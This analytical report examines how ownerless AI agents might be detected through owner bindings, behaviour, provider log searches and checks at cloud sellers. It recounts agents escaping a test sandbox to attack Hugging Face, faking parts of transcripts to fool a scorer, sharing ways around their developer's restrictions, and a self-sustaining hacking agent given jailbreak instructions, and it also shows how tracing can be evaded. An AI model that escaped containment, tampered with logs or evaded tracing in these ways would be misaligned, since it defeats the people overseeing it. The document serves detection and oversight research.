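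Simple forgery is the easiest to catch. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 414,210 visits to one marketplace by bots that posed as AI agents while trying stolen passwords. An agent's name in a web request is only text, so anyone can copy it. A checkpoint that required a signature could have rejected these visits, but it would also have turned away honest agents that don't sign.

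Four kinds of false binding would pass a signature check, because a real issuer did sign the record:

| False binding | What the verifier sees | Check that could reveal it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen credential** | A genuine record, perhaps used from an unfamiliar machine | Tie the credential to one machine, or ask the owner to approve the action | Owners' time, and agents that can't easily move |
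| **Former owner's record** | A genuine record, used by the right agent on its usual machine | Ask the owner to confirm the agent | Owners who are away lose their binding |
| **Lent name** | A living person who renews on time | Ask that person to explain the agent and pause it | Interviews and interrupted work |
| **Shell company** | A properly registered company | Find out who controls the company | Slow reviews and less privacy |

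Suppose that 50 of the 100 daily ownerless sessions in the invented population carry a false, stolen or borrowed binding. This replaces the earlier assumption that 60 came from abandoned agents with valid bindings. A search for missing bindings can then find at most 50 ownerless sessions, however complete adoption is. If 1% of owned sessions are unbound, one flag in 201 is correct. If all owned sessions are bound, every flag is correct, but the search still misses the other 50 ownerless sessions. Those 50 are among 999,950 bound sessions, so a bound session has about one chance in 20,000 of being ownerless.

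### Stolen credentials

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from the Salesforce systems where companies keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August, and they think the attacker mainly wanted more passwords and access keys. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The tokens were genuine and came from a real product. Larsen and colleagues don't suggest that the attacker was an ownerless agent, but such an agent could have used the same tokens.

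AI agents can also obtain credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working ones, and Jadhav (2026) reports in *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* that attackers now use agents to steal them.

How easily a thief can take a credential depends partly on how its owner keeps it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords that programs use with each other, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities of their own. Both figures come from a survey by the vendor Gravitee, *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, and count organisations, not agents. The paper describes the remaining organisations as using either shared keys or logins borrowed from people, so about a third would be using borrowed logins if each organisation gave only one answer.

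A survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) carried out for Strata Identity, another vendor, also found that the most common ways for agents to log in were fixed API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. A verifier who receives a shared key can't tell which agent sent it, and a thief has more places to find a copy.

A verifier could instead require a key that can't leave its owner's machine. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that an agent usually stores the credential it uses, so whoever takes over the agent also gets the credential. Its design gives the key to separate software, which signs on the agent's behalf. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps the key in hardware and adds human approval of individual actions. Based on expectations rather than tests, it lists attacks that this design would have blocked, including Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread by publishing infected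 software and would have needed a person's approval for each publication.

If each of the 999,950 bound sessions needed one ten-second approval, owners would spend about 2,800 hours a day on approvals, or 56 hours for each ownerless session with a false binding. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warned of "consent exhaustion", when people receive too many requests to consider each one. Asking owners to approve only large payments or changes to an account would be more practical.

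Keeping the key on one machine doesn't help if someone takes over the agent there. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can redirect the agent by planting instructions in text it reads, while its credentials still pass every test.

### A former owner's record

An abandoned agent already holds a genuine record, and examining its credential cannot reveal that the owner has gone. Conversely, an owner may retire an agent but forget to cancel its credential, which another agent could then pick up and use. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists leftover identities and dormant credentials among the risks of agents.

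An expiry date limits both problems if a person has to renew the credential. Before a credential expires, a seller could catch an abandoned agent by asking the issuer when a person last confirmed it and requiring a new confirmation before a large order. A company with 200 agents would spend about 67 hours a year on renewals if it renewed each credential four times a year, at five minutes per renewal. The seller's extra check would cost more in lost sales, because some owners would be asleep or on holiday.

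*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends checking an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. That check is another chance to ask the owner to confirm the binding. If an AI company retired a model and an abandoned agent switched to the replacement automatically, the agent would lose its binding unless somebody confirmed it again.

### A lent name

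Renewal can't expose a person who deliberately renews for an agent they don't control. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how a similar arrangement developed on Idena, a blockchain designed to give each human one account and one vote. Every one to three weeks, all participants simultaneously had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Bots didn't manage to create fake accounts by solving these puzzles between 2019 and 2022, the period the paper covers.

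Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking a fifth of each account's earnings. If anyone withdrew that money, the account lost its verified status, so buyers couldn't trust sellers not to withdraw it straight after a sale. Organisers got round this by holding the keys themselves and paying people to keep solving the puzzles. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. This was worthwhile for rewards as low as $2 to $14 per person every few weeks. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

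Lending an owner binding would be riskier, because the lender would have to answer for what the agent did. People who understood this would probably charge more or refuse, but someone who thought they were signing up for a survey would do neither.

An issuer could ask the named person what the agent does, then ask them without warning to pause it, and check whether it stops. Someone who had lent their name and given away the keys might fail this test, but they might pass if they could still reach whoever runs the agent. The test would also interrupt agents with honest owners. Issuers could also look for many named people who receive money from the same source, but they would have to share their customers' financial details to do it.

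Lending is also common among people who mean no harm, which makes paid lending harder to notice. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, in which speakers imagined a traveller called Sarah who gives her household's AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares. One night it spends 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked about a flight or someone hijacked the account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the general point that existing customer checks identify the human but reveal nothing about the agent.

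According to Biometric Update, United announced in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents, while Delta accepts agents on customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. Indicio's speakers objected that blocking also shuts out Sarah. They thought giving her assistant its own key would show which agent acted but not who gave the order, and would let websites track the family wherever the agent used the key. A central list of approved agents would give the airline a single place to stop Sarah's agent, but whoever ran the list would see all her bookings. Indicio sells an alternative to all these approaches.

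### A shell company

Someone could also register a company solely to appear on an agent's owner binding, and the verifier would see a real business. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that an agent act through a company called an A-corp, which signs everything the agent does. An investigator could then trace a suspicious purchase from the token that authorised it to the company's master key, and from there to the company and its human principal. With a shell company, the trail would stop at the company, or at a director who has lent their name.

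The issuer would therefore have to find whoever controls the company and question that person as it would an individual owner. If this took two hours per company, an issuer with 10,000 business customers would need about ten full-time staff for a year. Owners would lose some privacy, and small firms with little paperwork would probably wait longest.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that strict requirements favour organisations that have the resources to meet them, whether or not those organisations are more trustworthy, and that legitimate users who can't comply carry on elsewhere without oversight. In the invented population, if lenient checks left 50 ownerless sessions with false bindings and 0.1% of owned sessions unbound, a search could find 50 ownerless sessions, and one flag in 21 would be right. If stricter checks halved the false bindings but raised the share of owned sessions left unbound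 to 1%, the search could find 75 ownerless sessions, but only one flag in 134 would be right.

### Why the remaining agents are likely to be more capable

Stealing a key, persuading someone to lend a name and setting up a company all take skill or money. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that people who use agents maliciously would have to take extra steps to stay anonymous, such as opening accounts that disguise who they are, because online services already ask for accounts and payment. Payment may be a weaker barrier than this suggests. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove told a conference in 2026 that credit cards aren't strongly bound to an identity.

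An agent that can overcome these obstacles would probably also be better at earning money and renting servers. Suppose 40 of the 100 ownerless sessions come from highly capable agents, and that 36 of those 40 and 14 of the other 60 carry false bindings. The search for missing bindings would miss 50 sessions, 72% of them from highly capable agents, and find only four of their sessions. A lack of money might not hold such agents back for long, since even the blog-writing agent's surplus of up to $32 in a week would have exceeded Idena's rewards.

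Abandoned agents are an exception, because they need no skill to keep their former owner's record. If they accounted for most of the false bindings, the sessions the search missed might be no more capable than those it found. Careless owners would also make theft easier, since an agent needs little skill to use a key left in a shared folder.

### What a false binding leaves behind

A false binding gives investigators a person or company to question and an issuer that knows how it checked them, whatever the law requires of the seller that accepted the record. A theft victim can explain where the key was stored. A former owner's employer or family may be able to switch the agent off, and someone who lent their name may know who paid them. These leads make a false binding riskier for whoever arranged it than no binding, which leaves investigators without a name to start from.

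In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) consider existing investigation methods good enough for individual incidents. Investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payments and court orders. This is difficult to do for many incidents because each one needs separate work across several organisations.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace agents that use a model on an AI company's servers. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The AI company searches a short period of its logs for the phrase and finds the account whose request contained it. In their tests this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. If the operator filters out odd phrases, the investigator can instead vary content that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject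 and layout of a web page.

This method can't trace an agent that runs its own model, and the account it finds may be in a false name. But it gives investigators a second record to compare with the binding. If the two name different parties, somebody should be able to explain why. The explanation will often be innocent, because many agents run on their developer's account.

The issuer can also cancel a false binding, but doing so affects every agent that uses it. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft, the company behind Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once, which cut off both the thief and every customer. This wasn't enough, and eight days later Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

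Shared keys make cancellation more disruptive. If a company's 200 agents all used one stolen key, cancelling it to stop the thief would also stop all 200 agents. *How to Count AIs* recommends separate tokens, so that an IT department can cancel the one on a stolen laptop without affecting anyone else. Few companies could quickly work out which agents a cancellation would stop. In the Strata survey, Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% kept a real-time register of their agents.

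Credential sharing helps investigators when agents copy themselves. Otsuka and colleagues note that hundreds of copies can present one credential. If the 50 sessions with false bindings shared ten credentials, cancelling those ten would leave all 50 unbound at any checkpoint that looked up cancellations. The search could then find up to 100 ownerless sessions instead of 50, until some of the agents obtained new bindings. But someone first has to suspect one of the ten credentials, and an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody gives a counterparty little reason to question it.

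## Detecting the same agents by what they do

An agent with a stolen or outdated binding passes every credential check, so the first sign of a problem is usually something the agent does. Behaviour-based detection looks for such signs whether or not the agent has a binding. This evidence usually shows that software is at work or doing harm, but on its own it rarely shows whether anyone is still responsible for the agent.

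### The traces an agent leaves and who can see them

A website can see when each request arrives and what it asks for. Agents often work faster than people and, unlike simple scripts, change their approach when something fails. Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes software that created an administrator account on a company's server and failed to log in to it. Within 31 seconds, it had corrected its own code and logged in. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, found plain-English notes in the code explaining each step. According to @IT's *31秒で失敗を修正 考えながらランサムを仕掛けるAI攻撃者の実態* (2026), Sysdig counted more than 600 purposeful pieces of attack code and thought it likely that an AI model played the central role.

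None of this suggests that the agent was ownerless. It left a ransom note asking for Bitcoin and connected to the attacker's server every half hour, so somebody probably expected to collect the money.

Operators can disguise these patterns by making an agent pause between requests, and they can also disguise its location. A website sees each visitor's network address, and public records show which company controls that address. If the company is a cloud provider, only the provider can identify the customer who was using the machine. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* predicts that malicious agents will copy today's malicious bots, which send their traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households.

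Repeated text and usernames can show that several accounts belong together, even if they use different addresses. Anyone can search public pages for the same unusual phrase, but only the site's owner can compare private messages or login records. An operator can avoid text matches by having each agent word its messages differently.

A honeypot is a decoy server that imitates a real service attackers might want. Honest visitors have little reason to use it, so its owner has far less innocent traffic to sort through than the owner of an ordinary website. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) also hid instructions to AI models in the decoy's text, which a model might obey but a script would ignore. The speed of the reply helps to tell a model from a person. Over about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and identified eight potential AI agents. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt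 in a million would produce about eight false positives, so the result depends on an error rate that is extremely hard to measure.

Smaller experiments show more clearly how an agent behaves inside a decoy. daily.dev describes a decoy that received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single address on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The visitor kept switching tools, picked fake passwords out of hidden notes in the web page and changed strategy partway through.

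The most detailed traces are in the logs of companies that sell access to AI models. These can contain an agent's instructions, what it read and what it did next, all linked to an account. Outsiders usually can't see them, and a company may not look until someone gives it a reason. An agent that runs its own model leaves no logs with these companies.

### The agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports that AI agents left around 18,000 messages on a handful of public wikis, under more than 3,700 names, between 11 May and 22 June 2026. DseWiki received most of them, though counts vary, and Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 agent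 edits there. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and shared ways around the restrictions OpenAI had placed on them.

This activity was easy to notice because the site normally received one edit every six months. TechSpot reports that a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and that one agent responded by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later. The moderator could not learn who was running the agents by deleting their pages. Sydney Von Arx, who leads the research group Nightingale, and three co-authors published their findings on 4 September, 74 days after the last of these messages.

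They attributed the agents to OpenAI partly because the agents said they were OpenAI's and used names in its style. Also, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies use Azure too, and an agent can call itself anything, so this evidence could also fit an agent with a different owner or none. TechSpot lists stronger evidence, including page requests from ChatGPT and visits from addresses that OpenAI owned, but notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

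Other investigators used the wiki messages to find more sites. The Standard carried a Reuters report on six individuals and groups who searched for the same text, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. All those Reuters spoke to had found more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding others. These searches work only on public pages where agents repeated themselves, so the total could be much higher.

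If the attribution is right, the agents had an owner throughout and were escaped agents in the terms used earlier. OpenAI's later conduct supports the attribution. After Reuters presented its findings, OpenAI contacted the University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, and emailed Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki.

Requiring a binding on DseWiki's editing page would probably not have stopped the agents. The researchers think OpenAI let its agents read web pages but not post to them, and that the agents got around this by using old wikis that accept edits through unusual commands. A checkpoint would have had to cover those commands too, on software that hardly anyone was maintaining. Searching for agents without a binding would have been no better, since almost all legitimate agents also lacked one.

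If OpenAI had attached a binding to every request leaving its systems, the moderator might have been able to look up the responsible company in May, and outsiders might have depended less on OpenAI to come forward. In Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), Von Arx says that she and her co-authors believe OpenAI knew about the activity and failed to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it could not respond immediately because the researchers had declined to share the report before publication.

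### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct access to the internet. Some agents escaped through Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

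OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show that staff saw parts of the problem well before anyone connected them.

| Date | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | It saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | They traced suspicious network scanning to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
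| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | They found that Artifactory had an unauthorised user and administrator-level changes, and took it offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the attack without naming OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
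| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring system | It raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They compared evidence and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents |

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link by matching credentials, which neither could have done from its own records alone. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

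Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week earlier, which it could do without knowing whose agents they were. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals to 17,613 recovered actions, beginning on 9 July. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, reports that a security company's monitoring also catalogued 544 files and other objects that the agents had placed in two public Hugging Face repositories. These records show in detail what the agents did, but the evidence at Hugging Face might have looked much the same if an ownerless agent had carried out the attack.

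OpenAI owned the agents. It stopped active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating and shut down the main model involved by 25 July. Requiring a binding would probably not have prevented the July attack. The agents used real Hugging Face users' credentials and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, so their requests would have appeared to come from a known user, and a checkpoint might not have identified them as an agent's. Even if Artifactory had attached a binding to each outgoing request, the agents could perhaps have removed it, because they obtained administrator access to Artifactory.

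A binding might have helped more than six weeks before the attack. On 26 May, other agents reached Hugging Face through WebCache, a service OpenAI used to control web access, and used six exposed user credentials to create a repository there. If WebCache had attached OpenAI's name to each request, Hugging Face could have seen an OpenAI agent using other people's accounts. Someone there would still have had to notice the mismatch and report it, and OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the attack.

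OpenAI's own logs would have been a better source, since they held the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran records of the attack through the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. How useful that would be in practice depends on how many harmless actions it would also flag.

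Logs aren't fully reliable, however. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, by making one command appear to be another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings may concern different records. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and generally said so in their reasoning, which made the tampering easier to find than if they had set out to deceive an investigator. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

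### Symantec's decoy AI service

In 2026, the cybersecurity company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI model anyone on the internet could use without a password. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that most of these were probes of the service, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many agents visited. Symantec did not say how many attackers were behind the requests, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

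One operator sent the decoy an agent's complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions described about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling hijacked computers. The agent was to install cryptocurrency-mining software and continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec did not observe the planned 100,000 steps. A day later, a request from a different address included a disguised script for installing the mining software.

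Somebody owned this agent or had owned it recently. They had written instructions to get past an AI model's safety training, and they stood to gain from the mining. They used other people's models, so they didn't have to pay for one or risk a provider closing their account. But the captured request didn't show who they were, or whether they would still be watching the agent 50,000 steps later.

Symantec thought the agent was designed to sustain itself, because each break-in could pay for the next. If its operator disappeared during a long run, the agent might carry on without an owner, earning or taking the money and computing power it needed. A decoy it visited afterwards could receive exactly the same request as one it visited before.

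A binding requirement would have changed little, because the agent was looking for model servers that didn't require a password. Any server that began requiring a binding would have kept it out, but so would an ordinary password. The operator would have had no reason to register the agent and would have wanted to hide it. In a similar case from March, Zenity Labs captured the 140,000-character instructions of a hacking agent called Strix. The instructions barred the agent from using its own name or any identifiable marker in requests to websites. They still exposed it, because whoever ran the model server could read them.

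### Tracing an agent through its model's logs

The same weakness makes it possible to trace some agents deliberately, using the log searches that Chocron and colleagues propose. Shambaugh, for instance, could have put a made-up reference code in a GitHub comment, since his attacker was set up to answer comments. He would then have needed someone with the authority to request a search. The search would have had to cover several companies, because the operator switched between their models.

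If the operator's software rewrites everything the model reads, a code won't survive, and the investigator has to vary features that the agent needs for its work instead. The procedure is as follows:

1. The investigator draws up a list of features that could appear naturally, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page.
2. They secretly choose *k* of these at random and work them into a conversation or page.
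3. They record when the agent reads it.
4. The AI company checks only the sessions active around that time, and reports those in which it detects at least *m* of the *k* features.

The choice must be secret because an operator may know the full list. The tests below used *k* = 5. The company reported a match at four features for web and hacking agents and at three for conversations.

| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting every known feature | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
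|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scraping | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording did little to hide the web and hacking agents. An operator who knew the full list of features could hide a conversation agent much better by rewriting messages. But in a separate test with nine features, this rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers. A scam agent that loses a quarter of the numbers people send it would probably make mistakes. Rewriting also cut the share of challenges the hacking agent solved from 39% to 17% in one run.

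An operator could instead throw away every conversation that contained too many of the listed features. With nine features and a threshold of six, this would discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

Even a 1.5% false-match rate would produce 150 wrong matches alongside the right one if 10,000 conversations were active at the relevant time. The stricter setting of six features out of nine cuts the rate to 0.20%, or 20 wrong matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. An investigator could also repeat the procedure with newly chosen features and keep only the conversations that matched twice. If errors were independent, two rounds at 1.5% would leave about two wrong matches in 10,000, and the right conversation would match in both rounds about 93% of the time. Errors may not be independent, because a long conversation that happens to contain many of the features is more likely to match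 again.

The hacking result is also less certain than the others. Chocron and colleagues measured its error rate on only 150 unmarked sessions. In both the hacking and web tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marked ones easier to find.

A match identifies an account, and the company can suspend that account or write to its holder. This makes the method useful for abandoned agents too. If the company suspended the account and nobody complained, that would be better evidence that the agent was ownerless than a missing binding.

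The method misses agents that run their own model, and it also struggles with agents that use somebody else's, because a search based on a stolen key leads to the victim's account. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models, in more than 130 countries. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Such a server may keep no useful log, and its owner may not know that anyone else is using it. The method would also miss agents that copy a model onto household devices, as in Zhou and Freeman's experiments.

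### Error rates in tests of behaviour

Most of the evidence on behaviour-based detection comes from cases where it worked. Investigators publish the attacks they traced and seldom know how many they missed. Security companies count agents in large amounts of traffic, but they label that traffic themselves. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* makes this point about a report by the company Human Security, whose labels could be wrong because malicious traffic often misrepresents its origin.

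Controlled tests give error rates, but not for detecting ownerless agents. Chocron and colleagues measured how often a company can find a particular session, and Wang and colleagues, in the study described earlier, measured how well software can tell agents from people. Researchers ran the agents in both studies, so none was ownerless. An experiment on ownerless agents would need agents already known to have no owner, along with ordinary agents doing similar work.

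It would also need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a test wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 owned sessions, researchers would have to run the test on about 3,000 owned sessions without a false alarm.

### Which method suits which agent

A missing binding and suspicious behaviour are evidence of different things, so each method works best on different agents.

| Kind of agent | Searching for a missing binding | Searching by behaviour |
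|---|---|---|
| **Abandoned** | Misses the agent until its binding expires, unless it never had one | Weak, since the agent may carry on with the same harmless work as before |
| **Escaped** | Unreliable, since the company may not have registered it and it may use other people's credentials | Strong in the company's own logs, provided that someone follows up the alerts |
| **Released** | Finds the agent wherever a counterparty asks for a binding | Good if the agent causes trouble or uses a hosted model |
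| **Self-replicated** | Finds a copy that doesn't carry its parent's credentials | Depends mainly on the owner of the machine, as a copy with its own model leaves no provider log |
| **Hidden owner** | Finds the agent, but can't tell it from an ownerless one | Can lead to an account, and sometimes to the owner |

Both methods have the most difficulty detecting abandoned agents whose bindings are still valid. The binding eventually expires, and a search for missing bindings can then find the agent, but its behaviour shows no similar change unless its work depends on replies that have stopped coming.

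Behaviour was much better evidence in the three incidents above because the agents did things their targets could recognise as abnormal. Detecting agents by behaviour may not work as well on ownerless agents in general, many of which may never attack anyone.

### Combining behaviour with a missing binding

Suppose a behaviour test catches 80% of ownerless sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of owned ones. These rates are invented, and no experiment has shown that a test can reach them. In the usual population of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them ownerless, the test would flag 80 ownerless sessions and about 1,000 owned ones, so about 7% of its flags would be right.

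The result improves if investigators keep only the flagged sessions that also lack a binding. As before, u is the share of owned sessions that lack one.

| Test | Ownerless sessions flagged | Owned sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Behaviour and no binding, u = 97.7% | 80 | 977 | 8% |
| Behaviour and no binding, u = 10% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
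| Behaviour and no binding, u = 1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| No binding alone, u = 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

At the adoption level implied by Arkose's figure, checking for a binding adds almost nothing to the behaviour test. Once 99% of owned sessions are bound, the check removes 990 of the behaviour test's 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing the combined test's flags would take 15 hours of work a day, compared with 180 hours for behaviour alone and about 1,680 for missing bindings alone.

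The calculation multiplies the odds that a session is ownerless by the strength of each piece of evidence:

odds after both tests = b/(1 − b) × d/a × s/u,

where b is the base rate, d is the share of ownerless sessions the behaviour test catches, a is the share of owned sessions it wrongly flags, and s is the share of ownerless sessions without a binding. With b = 0.0001, d = 0.8, a = 0.001, s = 1 and u = 0.01, the odds come to about 8 to 1, or 89%.

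Multiplying d/a by s/u assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that unbound owned agents are no more likely than bound ones to look suspicious, and that the test catches bound and unbound ownerless agents equally often. The first condition probably fails, because fraudsters have reasons to avoid registering and also behave badly. If the test flagged 1% of unbound owned sessions instead of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms at u = 1%, and only 44% of flags would be correct.

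The calculation also assumes that every ownerless agent is unbound. If 60 of the 100 ownerless sessions came from abandoned agents with valid bindings, s would be 0.4. The combined test would then flag 32 ownerless sessions and ten owned ones, so 76% of flags would still be right, but it would miss 68 ownerless sessions. Investigators could also look at sessions that are flagged for their behavior but have a binding. At best this would find 48 of the 60, along with 990 false alarms. It would find far fewer if the abandoned agents behaved normally.

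The order of the tests affects how many visitors have to present a binding. If a website watched behaviour first and asked for a binding only when that test raised a flag, it would question 1,080 agent sessions a day instead of 1,000,000. At u = 1%, about 990 of those sessions would come from owned agents that could present a binding without delaying a person, and the same 90 sessions would remain for investigators.

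People complicate this because they have no agent binding to show. If the same websites received 1,000,000 human sessions a day and the behaviour test wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would add 1,000 human sessions to the 90 remaining agent sessions. Unless those people could quickly prove they were human, only about 7% of the remaining sessions would be from ownerless agents, the same share as with the behaviour test alone.

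## Checking agents where they buy computing power and services

A company that rents out servers can ask every customer for identification, because customers already have to open an account and pay. A website that asked every human visitor for identification would drive many of them away. Because the server company can check everyone, it doesn't have to tell people and agents apart, the step that caused most of the false alarms in the last calculation.

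Sellers also get repeated chances to check. An AI model costs money for every hour it runs, so an agent without a sponsor has to keep earning or stealing. Qu and colleagues describe the earning as a loop. The agent sells something and receives the money in a wallet it controls. It spends the money on model access, tools, servers and payment fees, and keeps some in reserve. Once its savings exceed what they call a replication budget, it rents another server, copies its code and settings there, and starts a second agent that earns for itself. At each stage the agent deals with people or companies that buy its work, move its money or sell it computing power, and any of them could ask who is responsible for it.

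Checking accounts takes much less time than checking sessions. Suppose the 1,000,000 daily agent sessions in the invented population came from 20,000 customer accounts, and each customer needed five minutes to prove who was responsible. Checking every account would take a one-time total of about 1,670 hours, whereas reviewing unbound sessions by hand took about 1,680 hours every day when 1% of owned sessions lacked a binding.

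### Renting a server from a cloud provider

No US rule appears to make cloud providers verify the identity of ordinary customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts (Justia, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the document from March 2025. An ownerless agent has no nationality, so a provider could have applied the rule to such an agent only by asking every customer where they were from.

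The department adopted a different rule in November 2026, aimed at Chinese and other restricted companies that rent advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign.

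Like the detection argument, the warning sign treats missing information about a customer as evidence. But the rule concerns the location of a customer's parent company, not whether anyone controls the software the customer runs. It also applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so an agent renting one chip would be far below the limit.

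Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that, under the rule, data centres may need to know about their customers' customers, because a restricted company could rent through an intermediary. This could also help find ownerless agents. If an agent bought server time from a reseller, the data centre would otherwise see only the reseller's account.

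So checks on small customers depend mostly on what each provider chooses to require. AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 test of the skills needed for self-replication, suggests how far an agent might get. One task was to sign up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, using simulated email and text-message codes. The models were good at navigating providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size and sending cryptocurrency.

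The models completely failed a know-your-customer check, the kind of identity check banks use, which required a photograph of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. They often drew the card from scratch with a few simple shapes. AISI concluded that the models would struggle to use ordinary banks without human help, but expected much better results soon because improved image generators had come out after its tests.

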